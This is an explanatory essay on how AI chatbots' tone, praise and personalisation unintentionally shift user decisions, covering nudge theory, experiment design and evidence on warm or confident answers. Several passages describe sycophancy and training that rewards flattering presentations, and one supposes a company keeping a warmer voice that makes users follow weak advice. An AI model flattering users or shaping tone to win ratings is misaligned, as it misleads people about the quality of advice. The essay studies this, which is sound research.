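# How tone, feedback and personalisation in AI systems unintentionally nudge user decisions

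## What an unintended nudge is

A nudge is a feature of how options are presented that predictably shifts what people choose, without removing any option or significantly changing its cost. It is unintended when no one designed it to influence the decision. Chatbots, writing assistants and recommendation feeds present people with options all day, and they can nudge people unintentionally through their tone, the feedback they give, or how they tailor answers to the person asking.

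Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether she should accept a job at another hospital. The new job is permanent and pays 12% more than her current one, but it includes night shifts and adds forty minutes to her commute. One version of the chatbot congratulates her, starts with the pay and the contract, and ends with the night shifts and the commute. Another version doesn't congratulate her, starts with the night shifts and the commute, and ends with the pay and the contract. Both versions give the same four correct facts and conclude that the offer is slightly better than her current job. She accepts the job after reading the first answer, but she would have declined it if she had read the second.

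The nurse is invented, but questions like hers are common. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sorted 37,657 conversations in which people asked for guidance and found that over 75% concerned health, careers, relationships or money. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which participants reported following an AI's advice on such matters after a 20-minute conversation. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a record of what participants did.

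### Nudges and choice architecture

The term comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *The Cafeteria*, the introduction to their book *Nudge* (2008), defines a nudge as "any aspect of the choice architecture" that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any options or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. For example, a school canteen can nudge students towards fruit by placing it at eye level, but banning junk food would not count as a nudge because it removes an option.

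Choice architecture is the way options are presented to people, including which options appear, their order, the default and the wording. Anyone who organises this presentation is a choice architect, usually without realising it. Examples include a doctor describing treatments and a parent describing colleges. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) add in *Choice Architecture* that the features that influence a decision may be "noticed and unnoticed".

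Nudges can have large effects. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites Madrian and Shea's finding that automatic enrolment in US retirement plans raised participation among new hires from 49% to 86%. But automatic enrolment is a default, which takes effect when people do nothing. A chatbot's warm tone doesn't work that way, so the pension figure doesn't show how strongly tone affects decisions.

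The original definition mentions only economic incentives. Hansen and Jespersen (2013) point out in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that, read literally, it would count an electric shock as a nudge. They adopt a broader version from the philosophers Hausman and Welch, which also rules out appreciably increasing the time, trouble or social sanctions a choice involves. This version suits chatbots better because the burdens they impose are seldom financial. A customer-service bot that makes people repeat a cancellation request five times adds so much time and trouble that calling it a nudge would understate the obstacle.

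Thaler and Sunstein also offer a test. A nudge influences real people, but "Econs", their name for perfectly rational choosers, would ignore it. Hansen (2016), in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, treats this test as the foundation of the concept. The nurse's greeting clearly meets the test, because "congratulations" carries no information about the job. Order is harder to classify, because a reader may reasonably infer that an adviser puts the most important point first. Confident wording is harder still. If a system sounds sure mainly when it is right, its confidence is information and following it is sensible, but confidence becomes a nudge to the extent that it doesn't match the system's accuracy.

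Digital nudging is commonly defined as using elements of a software interface, such as a preset option, to guide what people do. That definition would not cover the nurse's two answers, which would appear in the same window with the same buttons. In *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, Jesse and Jannach (2020) report a wider definition, from Meske and Potthoff, that includes information and interaction as well as design. Jesse and Jannach collected 87 nudging mechanisms from the literature, about half of which work by providing or emphasising information. They also regard an ordinary list of recommendations as a nudge, because it hides most of the available options and ranks the rest.

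Nudging overlaps with persuasion, manipulation and deceptive design. Persuasion is a change in what a user believes, feels or is confident about after an exchange, and a nudge can work with or without one. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement in an objectionable way, though theories differ on what makes it objectionable. Deceptive design, also known as "dark patterns", is wording or layout built to trick or pressure users into something that serves somebody else. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, group its forms in chatbot output by whether they distort what users take to be true, keep them talking or steer their choices. The wording of a deceptive design and an unintended nudge can be identical, but only the deceptive design was built to trick or pressure users.

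### Why no presentation is neutral

Thaler and Sunstein give the example of Carolyn, a fictional manager of school canteens who discovers that the arrangement of the food changes what children eat. She has to put the dishes in some order. If she chose it at random, the children in some schools would eat worse than those in others. She also couldn't copy what the children would choose if left to themselves, because what they choose depends on the order.

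The chatbot is in Carolyn's position. Its answer to the nurse has to put something first, even in a bare list of facts, and has to have a tone, even a flat one. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) extends the point to all conversation, since every participant, human or machine, has to structure the information somehow. In *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1*, Sunstein (2025) concludes from the same premise that it is pointless to object to nudging as such but reasonable to object to particular nudges.

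Every answer has some form, but that does not mean every form affects the decision, or that all forms affect it equally. If the nurse would decide the same way whichever point came first, the order is not a nudge. Shuffling the items still puts one at the top for each user, but across many users the system no longer favours the same one.

Hansen and Jespersen dispute a different step, the inference from "no design is neutral" to "we are always being nudged". They argue that this inference ignores the difference between a setting that happens to influence people and a person who intends to influence them, and that responsibility depends on this difference. They note that everyone dies eventually, but that this does not justify killing anyone. They would reserve the word "nudge" for intentional influence, which would make "unintended nudge" a contradiction in terms. Hansen's later definition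 also starts from "any attempt at influencing" people.

Intent matters when assigning blame, but defining a nudge by its effect is more practical for someone who has to find these effects in a working system. An experiment can show that a warm answer leads more people to accept a job, but it can't show what anyone meant by that answer. Thaler and Sunstein explicitly allow for unintentional nudges, and Hansen and Jespersen accept that accidental features of a setting can influence choices predictably. Both pairs therefore agree that the effect exists, and the dispute is over whether to call it a nudge and who is responsible for it.

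### What "unintended" can mean

The clearest case of an unintended nudge is an effect that nobody foresaw. Thaler and Sunstein give the example of employers paying staff every two weeks instead of monthly. Their employees save more because they get three pay cheques in each of two months a year, which may surprise the employers. A chatbot might similarly nudge users with a template that lists advantages before drawbacks because a designer found that order tidier.

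A nudge can also arise from optimisation. Developers set a learning system a goal, such as longer sessions or higher ratings, and training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. If a flattering presentation scores well, the system keeps it, even though nobody designed it. *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023) describes this process in social media and video games, where interfaces adapt to each user and shape decisions in ways that nobody can clearly trace to the original design. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) makes a related observation about shopping advice and calls language models "emergent choice architects". A shopper who asks for running shoes gets a handful of brands that no category manager picked. This is a less clear case of optimisation, since the shortlist may be a by-product of the text the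 model learned from, with no goal about brands behind it.

Sometimes people foresee an effect and accept it while aiming at something else. One suggestion Carolyn receives is to arrange the food for maximum profit, even if the children end up less healthy. A manager who did so would not be trying to harm the children, but she would know that their health could suffer. Similarly, an AI company might find in tests that a warmer voice leads people to follow weak advice more often, and release the voice anyway because subscribers stay longer. Nobody designed the voice to change decisions, so in a narrow sense the nudge is still unintended, but the lack of intent is a much weaker excuse here than it is for the tidy template.

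The distinction helps an investigator decide where to look. Design documents will not mention an effect that nobody foresaw, so only measurement can reveal it. If optimisation produced the nudge, the investigator would start with the training goal and data. If someone foresaw the nudge, internal test results may contain evidence of it. A nudge can also change category. The tidy template is an oversight until someone measures its effect on decisions, after which keeping it is a choice.

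### Where an answer's tone comes from

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the user's question, any standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, and the reply so far. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Many current models generate reasoning this way before the answer.

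If the nurse asks the same question twice, the reply may open with the pay one time and with the night shifts the next. The opening also affects the rest of the reply. After "Congratulations!", an enthusiastic second sentence is more likely than a guarded one.

The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, which contains many kinds of writing, from legal notices to love letters. They then train it further on examples of good replies and on judgements of which reply is better, sometimes including users' own approval. If the examples tend to open with a friendly line, friendly openings become more probable, and if the people judging the replies prefer confident ones, so do confident replies. This training adjusts one large set of numbers that affects both what the model states as fact and how it writes, so a developer who changes one cannot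 assume the other is unchanged.

Training shapes a model's tone even when nobody chooses that tone. A new version may greet, praise or hedge differently from the old one, although no one set out to change how people decide. Companies can also ask for a tone in the model's standing instructions, perhaps without considering how it might affect users' decisions, such as which job to take.

### Trust, persuasion and reliance

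After reading the warm answer, the nurse might rate the chatbot as more trustworthy, feel surer that the new job suits her, or sign the contract. The rating reflects trust, which is her attitude towards the system and is usually measured this way. Feeling surer is persuasion, a change in her belief, attitude or confidence. Signing is reliance if she is following the chatbot's advice, and overreliance if that advice is wrong. Any of these can occur without the others. She could enjoy the warm version and still turn the job down, or find it gushing and take the job because the hospital wanted a reply by Friday and she had nobody else to ask.

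Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 empirical studies that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is correct and reject it when it is not. They argue that trust ratings are not enough to determine this. Someone may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, while someone else may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) similarly found that students relied heavily on AI despite expressing low trust in it, both in interviews and while thinking aloud, because of its invented facts and weak mathematics. The paper's explanation is that students faced social barriers to asking a human expert that they did not face with an AI. Interviews of this kind show that trust and reliance can differ, but provide little evidence of how often they do.

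Trust can also rise without good reason. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites work in which citations increased users' trust even when the sources only weakly supported the answer. How pleasant a conversation feels is also a poor guide to its later effects. In the experiments reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with the user made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment than one that avoided it, but it had no discernible effect on their emotional health over a month of use.

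*Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that companies mostly hold chat logs, which record what users type next but show little of their private beliefs and later decisions. A nurse choosing between two decent jobs who types "thanks, I'll take it!" has not yet signed anything. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) adds that for personal and moral advice generally, there may be no single correct answer. A researcher can find out whether the nurse followed the advice, but showing that she relied on it too much would require a standard for the wrong choice, which may not exist when both jobs are decent.

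### The channels

An AI system can nudge users through its tone, which includes warmth, apparent personality and how confident the wording sounds. It can also nudge them through agreement and praise. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a system's tendency to side with users or flatter them more than the case warrants. Feedback on performance, such as that given by a tutoring or fitness app, may change what people attempt next. The system can also influence users by selecting and ordering the facts or options in a summary, a ranking or a suggested sentence. Leaving out a relevant fact directs attention to whatever remains. Personalisation adapts the system's manner of speaking, or its choice and framing of arguments, to the individual.

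A single answer usually combines several of these features. A reply to the nurse might open warmly, praise her careful thinking, put the pay first and bring up the mortgage she mentioned last week. If more people accept the job after that reply than after a plain one, the difference is the combined effect of all these features. Finding out which of them produced it requires testing further versions that change one feature at a time.

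## How to measure whether an AI system moved a decision

To find out whether a feature of an AI system changes a decision, researchers vary the feature at random and record what people decide. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a decision that people can state both before and after using the system, such as what share of their income to save.
2. Ask for a first answer before the AI gives any advice.
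3. Assign each person at random to a version of the system. The versions should differ only in the feature under test.
4. Ask for a final answer, and tell people that keeping the first one is as acceptable as changing it.
5. Compare the people who got the feature with a baseline group who did not.

The answer a person gives before seeing the AI's advice shows how far they could move towards it. Someone who already agreed with the AI cannot move closer, and counting her as influenced would credit the system with a decision she had already made. However, people who have written down a figure may feel bound to it, and the test will then understate the AI's effect. A less binding option is to ask only which way they are leaning.

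Random assignment matters because, in ordinary use, warm answers don't go to a random set of people. A nurse who writes excitedly about a job offer will probably get an excited reply, but she was also already more likely to accept the job. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* analysed 489,283 exchanges from real chat logs, so it can report which features of an answer are associated with users questioning it, but not which cause them to.

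It is hard to change only a language model's tone, because an instruction to sound friendly may also change which facts the model mentions. Researchers therefore have to check the transcripts. People or another language model can rate them without knowing which version of the system produced them. The ratings should show that the tone differed between versions while the facts stayed the same.

### Weight of advice

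When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the gap between the first answer and the advice that a person closes:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose people plan to save 10% of their income, and an AI advises them to save 20%. One group gets the advice in a friendly tone and then plans to save 16% on average. Another gets the same advice in a neutral tone and then plans to save 14%. The weight given to the advice is (16 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.6 in the friendly group and (14 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.4 in the neutral group. Tone accounts for the difference of 0.2, or two percentage points of income.

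A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. The weight is negative if she moved away from the advice and above 1 if she overshot it. It is undefined if her first answer equalled the advice, because the formula would divide by zero, and if her first answer was close to the advice, even a small change can produce a large weight. A person who moves from 19% to 21% after advice of 20% gets a weight of 2, though she changed her plan by only two points. Researchers should decide before the test how to treat such cases, and also report the change in ordinary units.

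### Choosing the baseline

The example so far compares two versions of the AI, so it can't show what using the AI did at all. That takes a group without it. Suppose people in such a group think again and end at 11%, and people who get a gushing version of the advice end at 18%. The friendly AI now has three different effects:

| Baseline | Effect of the friendly AI | What the comparison measures |
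|---|---|---|
| No AI (11%) | 5 points more | The effect of using this AI instead of deciding alone |
| Neutral AI (14%) | 2 points more | The effect of the friendly tone |
| Gushing AI (18%) | 2 points less | The effect of holding the tone back |

All three figures are correct. Trouble starts when someone measures one of them and reports another.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. If 60% of people answer a tax question correctly alone, 75% with a neutral AI and 68% with a friendly one, the friendly AI raises accuracy by eight percentage points compared with no AI, but its tone lowers accuracy by seven points compared with the neutral AI. The first comparison is relevant to whether people should use the product, and the second to whether the company should change the tone.

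*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) raises this problem about earlier research on flattering chatbots. It cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which people who used a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair a personal conflict than people who used an anti-sycophantic one. The experiment shows that the difference between the two systems matters, but not whether either system left people more or less willing than they would have been on their own.

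If the no-AI group answers straight away while everyone else chats for several minutes, the groups differ in thinking time as well as in advice. A researcher can give the no-AI group the same time and a page of plain facts, or check whether longer chats go with larger changes. Conlon and Schwardmann checked chat length and found no relationship.

Testing an exaggerated version of a feature can show whether people respond to it at all. If people's decisions shift further as warmth increases, for example, warmth is a more plausible cause. But the exaggerated version may not resemble anything on the market. Conlon and Schwardmann's deliberately sycophantic chatbot was more sycophantic than all 102 other models they compared it with. An effect that appears only with such a version is a warning about what a company could build, but weak evidence about current products.

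### Decisions with a right answer

Some decisions have an answer that a researcher can check, such as how much tax a household owes. The simplest measure is the switch rate:

switch rate = people who changed to the AI's answer ÷ people who first disagreed with the AI

It leaves out those who agreed from the start, since they had nothing to switch. But a high switch rate is good if the AI was right and bad if it was wrong, so researchers also need to split agreement by the quality of the advice:

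agreement with right advice = final answers that match right advice ÷ all final answers given after right advice

overreliance = final answers that match wrong advice ÷ all final answers given after wrong advice

Suppose a friendly tone raises agreement with right advice from 70% to 80%, and overreliance from 30% to 45%. On yes-or-no questions, anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer, so the tone changes the share of right answers by:

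(share of advice that is right × 10 points) − (share of advice that is wrong × 15 points)

The friendly tone raises people's accuracy by 7.5 points if the AI is right 90% of the time, but lowers it by 2.5 points if the AI is right half the time. It has no net effect on accuracy if the AI is right 60% of the time. In all these cases the tone makes people worse at telling good advice from bad, because the gap between how often they agree with correct advice and how often they agree with wrong advice falls from 40 points to 35. This change can't be seen from the overall agreement rate alone.

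To measure overreliance, researchers need cases where the system gives wrong advice, and a good system may produce too few. They can plant errors in the test, then weight the results by how often the real system errs. Without the weighting, a test in which half the advice is wrong would make a mostly reliable product look worse than it is.

### Decisions with several defensible answers

When a decision has no single correct answer, such as a nurse's choice between two decent jobs, a test can measure only how far the AI moved people. The test should then randomise which option the AI recommends. If the AI always recommends the option that most people would come to prefer after some thought, changes of mind that would have happened anyway will look like the AI's influence.

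Rankings allow a finer measure than a single choice, because a person can move part of the way. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, measured movement in this way when people ranked three stocks before and after talking to an AI. They used the Spearman footrule, which adds up how many places each item would have to move to turn one ranking into another:

footrule distance = sum, over all items, of |position in one ranking − position in the other|

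movement towards the AI = distance from first ranking to advice − distance from final ranking to advice

Suppose a person ranks three job offers C, A, B, and the AI recommends A, B, C. Offers A and B are each one place from their recommended positions and C is two, so the total distance is 4. She then changes her ranking to A, C, B. Now A is in its recommended place and B and C are each one place off, so the distance is 2. She has moved 4 − 2 = 2 towards the AI, and dividing this by her starting distance gives 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, the equivalent of the weight of advice for rankings. As before, people who fully agreed with the AI at the start are excluded from this ratio, because they could not move any closer to it.

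The footrule is coarse for short lists. With three items the distance can only be 0, 2 or 4, and both C, A, B and the complete reversal C, B, A are at distance 4 from A, B, C. Rahman and colleagues therefore also used the Kendall distance, which counts the pairs of items that the two rankings put in opposite order. The Kendall distance is 2 for C, A, B and 3 for the complete reversal.

Sometimes the AI has no recommendation of its own and mostly backs whatever the user already favours. Movement towards the advice then makes little sense as a measure, because the "advice" is the user's own leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann instead measured the gap between people who lean opposite ways, for example towards giving a lot and towards giving little:

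gap = average final answer of people leaning up − average final answer of people leaning down

effect on the gap = gap with the AI − gap without it

A positive effect means that the AI pushed people leaning up and people leaning down further apart, and a negative one that it drew them together. To combine thirty tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann expressed each answer in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers to that task normally vary. An ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people leaning down by 0.103, which narrowed the gap by 0.216. The average choice alone would have shown almost no effect, because the two movements nearly cancel out.

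The results also depend heavily on the baseline. The deliberately sycophantic chatbot left the two sides about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary chatbot did, but it looks harmless when compared with no chat, because that difference in the gap (−0.033) is indistinguishable from zero. A narrower gap is also not always an improvement. If the people leaning up were right, drawing the sides together made their decisions worse.

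### Separating tone from content

Friendly answers in real products often differ from neutral ones in content as well as tone. For instance, they may leave out an objection that would make the conversation less pleasant.

A 2×2 design separates such effects by testing every combination of two features. In the savings example, the researcher would write the advice in a neutral and a friendly tone, and give each tone both a balanced and a one-sided set of arguments. These invented results show the average weight of advice in each group:

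| | Balanced arguments | One-sided arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Friendly tone | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Researchers who compared only a neutral, balanced version with a friendly, one-sided one would find a difference of 0.4 and might attribute all of it to tone. In the full table, friendliness adds 0.2 when the arguments are balanced and 0.3 when they are one-sided, an average of 0.25. One-sided arguments add 0.1 in a neutral tone and 0.2 in a friendly one, an average of 0.15. Friendliness has a larger effect when the arguments are one-sided, which statisticians call an interaction.

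A 2×2 design that varies both tone and argument needs fewer participants than two separate experiments, because every participant counts towards both comparisons. But detecting an interaction between tone and argument takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, so a small test that finds no interaction does not rule one out.

The design works only if the versions differ as intended. Rahman and colleagues varied an AI's manner and its use of personal details separately, then asked participants whether they had noticed each kind of tailoring. Without this check, a null result might only mean that the friendly version wasn't noticeably friendly. They also used a language model to check that the evidence and recommendation stayed the same across the transcripts.

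### How many people a test needs

Suppose 40% of people accept a job offer after a neutral answer, and the researcher wants to be able to detect a rise to 50% after a friendly one. The standard formula for comparing two percentages, p₁ and p₂, is:

people per group = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventions. A result counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, and the test should have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists (80% power). Here the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group.

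Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% in the share of people who choose an option takes about 1,530 people per group, and detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many. Each baseline adds another group, so comparing a friendly AI with both a neutral AI and no AI requires three. Having each person make several decisions under different versions reduces the number of people needed, but the analysis must then account for similarities between the same person's answers.

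Small tests often miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. With 120 people per group, a test would detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of people choosing an option only about a third of the time. The observed difference would have to be roughly 12 or 13 points to be significant, which is more than the true difference of 10, so every significant result in the expected direction would overstate the effect.

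### Ways that tests mislead

Ratings are easy to collect, but they measure trust in an AI system rather than reliance on it. In the stock-ranking experiment, tailoring the arguments to a person's circumstances moved rankings towards the AI's without a detectable change in how people rated it, so a test based on ratings would have missed the nudge. Failing to detect a change doesn't show that there was none. To show that any change was negligible, a researcher has to specify in advance the largest difference that would count as negligible, then show that the data exclude anything larger.

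Another problem is testing many outcomes and reporting only the one that worked. If a feature has no effect on twenty unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. The Holm correction guards against this by setting a stricter threshold. With twenty outcomes, the smallest p-value (a measure of how easily chance could produce the result) must be below 0.05 ÷ 20, the next below 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on until one fails. One of Rahman and colleagues' comparisons had a p-value of 0.044, which would normally count as significant, but the corrected value was 0.351, which does not. Publishing the main outcome and the analysis plan before collecting data makes it harder to choose a favourable outcome afterwards.

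Hypothetical choices have no consequences, so someone may tell a researcher that she will save 16% of her income and then keep saving 10%. If an AI system's friendly tone mainly makes people want to sound agreeable, a hypothetical question will exaggerate its effect. Researchers can easily make small decisions real. Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, had people divide actual money with a stranger, though other tasks in their experiment were hypothetical, such as choosing a car to lease. For large decisions, researchers may have to wait and ask for a record of what the person did, such as a bank transfer or a signed contract.

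Most experiments also end within the hour. Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations lasted four minutes at most, and Rahman and colleagues' lasted ten. The effect of a warm voice could fade as users get used to it, or grow as they come to regard the system as a friend. Evidence from outside AI suggests that repetition can have lasting effects. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) cites research on letters that tell households about their energy use. After the letters stop, their effect shrinks by only 10 to 20% a year. A single chat might have no lasting effect, so researchers need to question participants again weeks later to find out. They then have to check that one group did not lose more people than the other in the meantime.

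Simulated users, which are language models playing the part of people, cost little and can be run in any number. But a model may respond to praise differently from a person, and it has no money at stake. Automated tests are better suited to measuring what a system writes. Conlon and Schwardmann sent sixty fixed opening messages to their chatbots and found that real participants converged less in the tasks where the first reply supported the user's leaning more strongly. Such a script can help researchers choose which versions to test on people, but measuring how many people change their minds still requires real participants.

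### The warning from deliberate nudges

Researchers have tested deliberate nudges for far longer than they have tested chatbots, and they still disagree about how well nudges work. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, 2022) combined more than 450 results from over 200 studies and about 2.1 million people. The average effect was 0.45 standard deviations, which later papers give as 0.43. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.43 would put about two-thirds of nudged people above the average for people who were not nudged.

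That average comes from published studies, and studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data by combining several statistical models of how results go missing, weighted by how well each fits. The average fell from 0.43 to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.14. When only the most precise result from each study was used, the average was 0.11.

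Overall, the data fitted a small effect about as well as no effect, so the paper doesn't prove that nudges do nothing, despite its title. For nudges that change how options are described, the average effect fell from 0.25 to 0.00, with strong evidence against an average effect. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was inconclusive. A chatbot's wording is closer to a description than to a default, so 0.00 is probably the better guide to its effect.

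Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got similar averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They put more weight on the variation between effects, which was so large that some nudges could work very well while others did nothing or backfired. A later review, *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025), concludes that researchers still cannot reliably predict which of these outcomes a nudge will have.

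The corrections have critics too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the observed effects are positive. The models assume that true effects spread evenly around their average, so an average near zero implies many unpublished negative results. But the same data could also come from many tiny positive effects and a few large ones, with few results missing, and the data alone cannot show which explanation is right. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) rejects such averages altogether, arguing that they include invalid tests and combine results that are not comparable.

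A standardised effect can mislead when scores within a group barely vary, because the difference between groups is divided by that variation. In one study in the collection, cafeteria customers ate more of a dish when the portion was larger, with an effect of 3.08 standard deviations. Replication Index traces this very large figure to customers who cleared their plates and so all had the same score. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. A chatbot test could exaggerate an effect in the same way if nearly everyone in a group gave the same answer.

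Government trials avoid much of the publication problem because researchers can obtain all of them, including the failures. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States. These teams test whether nudges lead more people to, for example, take up a public programme. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

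A larger body of evidence supports this. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 earlier meta-analyses, which covered incentives and training as well as nudges. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports a similar analysis of nudges alone by Hu and colleagues, where the effect fell from 0.27 to almost zero after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Hu and colleagues caution that such corrections can lower the estimate too much.

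None of these studies measured a chatbot's tone, and deliberate nudges, unlike unintended ones, are chosen because they seem likely to work. Still, experiments on AI face the same pressures. A laboratory that tries a dozen tones on small groups and publishes only the one that changed people's decisions will report a large effect, and so will a company that does this internally to justify a redesign.

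Researchers should therefore plan for small effects. Detecting an effect of 0.43 standard deviations takes about 85 people per group, but an effect of 0.11 takes about 1,300 and an effect of 0.04 about 9,800. Small effects can still matter when a system has many users. If a change of tone raised acceptance by 1.4 percentage points, a test with a few hundred people would almost certainly miss it, but among a million users, 14,000 more people would accept.

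## Testing tone: warmth, personality and confidence

In experiments so far, an AI system's tone has changed people's opinions of the system more reliably than their decisions. Training a model to sound warmer may also cause it to make more factual errors. Anyone who tests a chatbot's tone therefore has to measure both how people respond to the wording and whether the answers are still as accurate.

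### Why tone might sway a decision

The stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology, holds that people judge others by warmth (whether they mean to help or harm) and competence (whether they are able to). A chatbot that writes "Congratulations!" to a nurse with a job offer sounds like a friend, so she may check its advice less carefully for flaws.

The evidence that warmth has this effect is mixed. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites research by Xiao and colleagues in which sounding competent made a chatbot more acceptable to users but sounding warm did not. Warmth did make the chatbot seem less risky. Someone who sees little risk in following advice has less reason to check it, so a warm tone could increase reliance without making the advice more convincing. The paper also cites an experiment in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial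 adviser more, although its guidance was worse.

People may also judge advice by its tone when the evidence is hard to weigh. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss difficult reasoning questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. People were evidently poor at telling good advice from bad by its arguments alone, so tone could influence them, but the experiments didn't vary tone and therefore didn't test this.

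Confident wording could sway people because they take it as a sign of accuracy. That is often reasonable with human advisers, since people who know they are guessing tend to say so. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which an assertive tone changed how many factual errors people thought a language model's answer contained.

Tone can also make advice less persuasive. A joke in an assessment of a criminal defendant may suggest that the adviser isn't taking the question seriously.

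### Six tones and three tasks

In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) tested neutral, formal, authoritative, casual, humorous and romantic tones on 845 people. Each person did one of three tasks: rating how much they wanted to watch fictional films, how far they agreed with controversial propositions such as compulsory school uniforms, or how likely real defendants were to reoffend within two years.

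Participants answered the same items three times. They saw no AI text in the first round, a neutral AI text in the second, and the same text rewritten in a randomly assigned tone in the third, except for a baseline group that saw the neutral text again. The effect of tone is the change in answers between the second and third rounds.

| Task | People | Effect of tone on answers | Effect of tone on confidence |
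|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 292 | None detected (p = 0.18) | Not measured |
| Controversial propositions | 338 | Humour lowered agreement (p = 0.002 across all tones) | Some effect (p = 0.046), but no two tones clearly differed |
| Reoffending | 215 | None detected (p = 0.95) | Some effect (p = 0.042), but no two tones clearly differed |

The texts about controversial propositions all argued in favour, and people agreed with the propositions less after reading the humorous version than after the neutral, formal or authoritative one. Okoso and colleagues suggest that the jokes, one of which compared cancelling student debt to a "financial spa day", made the argument less credible.

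The only clear effect of tone in this experiment was on people's agreement with a proposition. Agreement is a belief, so this is an effect on persuasion. The task closest to a decision based on advice was scoring a defendant, where tone may have changed how sure people felt but did not detectably change their scores.

The design limits what the null results can show. Each group had 35 to 74 people, and Okoso and colleagues planned for an effect of half a standard deviation. Groups that small would nearly always miss an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. For the defendants, they measured only how far people's scores moved, not the direction, so a tone that moved some people towards the AI and others away from it would look the same as one that moved everyone towards it.

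The order of the rounds is another problem. Everyone read a neutral text before one in their assigned tone, so a joke in the third round was also a sudden change in tone. People might respond differently to a chatbot that has always been humorous.

Okoso and colleagues conclude that tone influences older people more. Their evidence comes mainly from the film task, where older people gave higher ratings after the formal text (r = 0.31) and lower ones after the romantic text (r = −0.31). A correlation of that size accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people. Age did not correlate significantly with the effect of tone in the other two tasks, and none of the five personality traits they measured did in any task. Men and women responded differently to tone in the film and reoffending tasks, but no follow-up comparison was significant. This evidence is too weak to justify adjusting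 a chatbot's tone to users' ages.

### Warm answers that are wrong

Yazan and colleagues tested the effect of warmth when a chatbot's advice was right and when it was wrong. They gave 199 people six factual questions with four possible answers each, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. For each person, the chatbot answered three randomly chosen questions correctly and the other three incorrectly.

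The chatbot was also randomly set to be neutral or warm. The warm answers were the neutral ones rewritten with emojis, emotional words, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. People could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). The odds are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing, so doubling them would take someone who agrees 40% of the time to about 57%. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from an 8% increase in the odds to almost a fourfold increase.

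Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth increased agreement when the chatbot was wrong. But warmth increased agreement with right answers by nearly as much, multiplying the odds by about 1.9, though this result only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Given their uncertainty, the two effects are far too similar to show that warmth has more influence when the advice is bad. A simpler reading is that warmth may make people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it is right or wrong.

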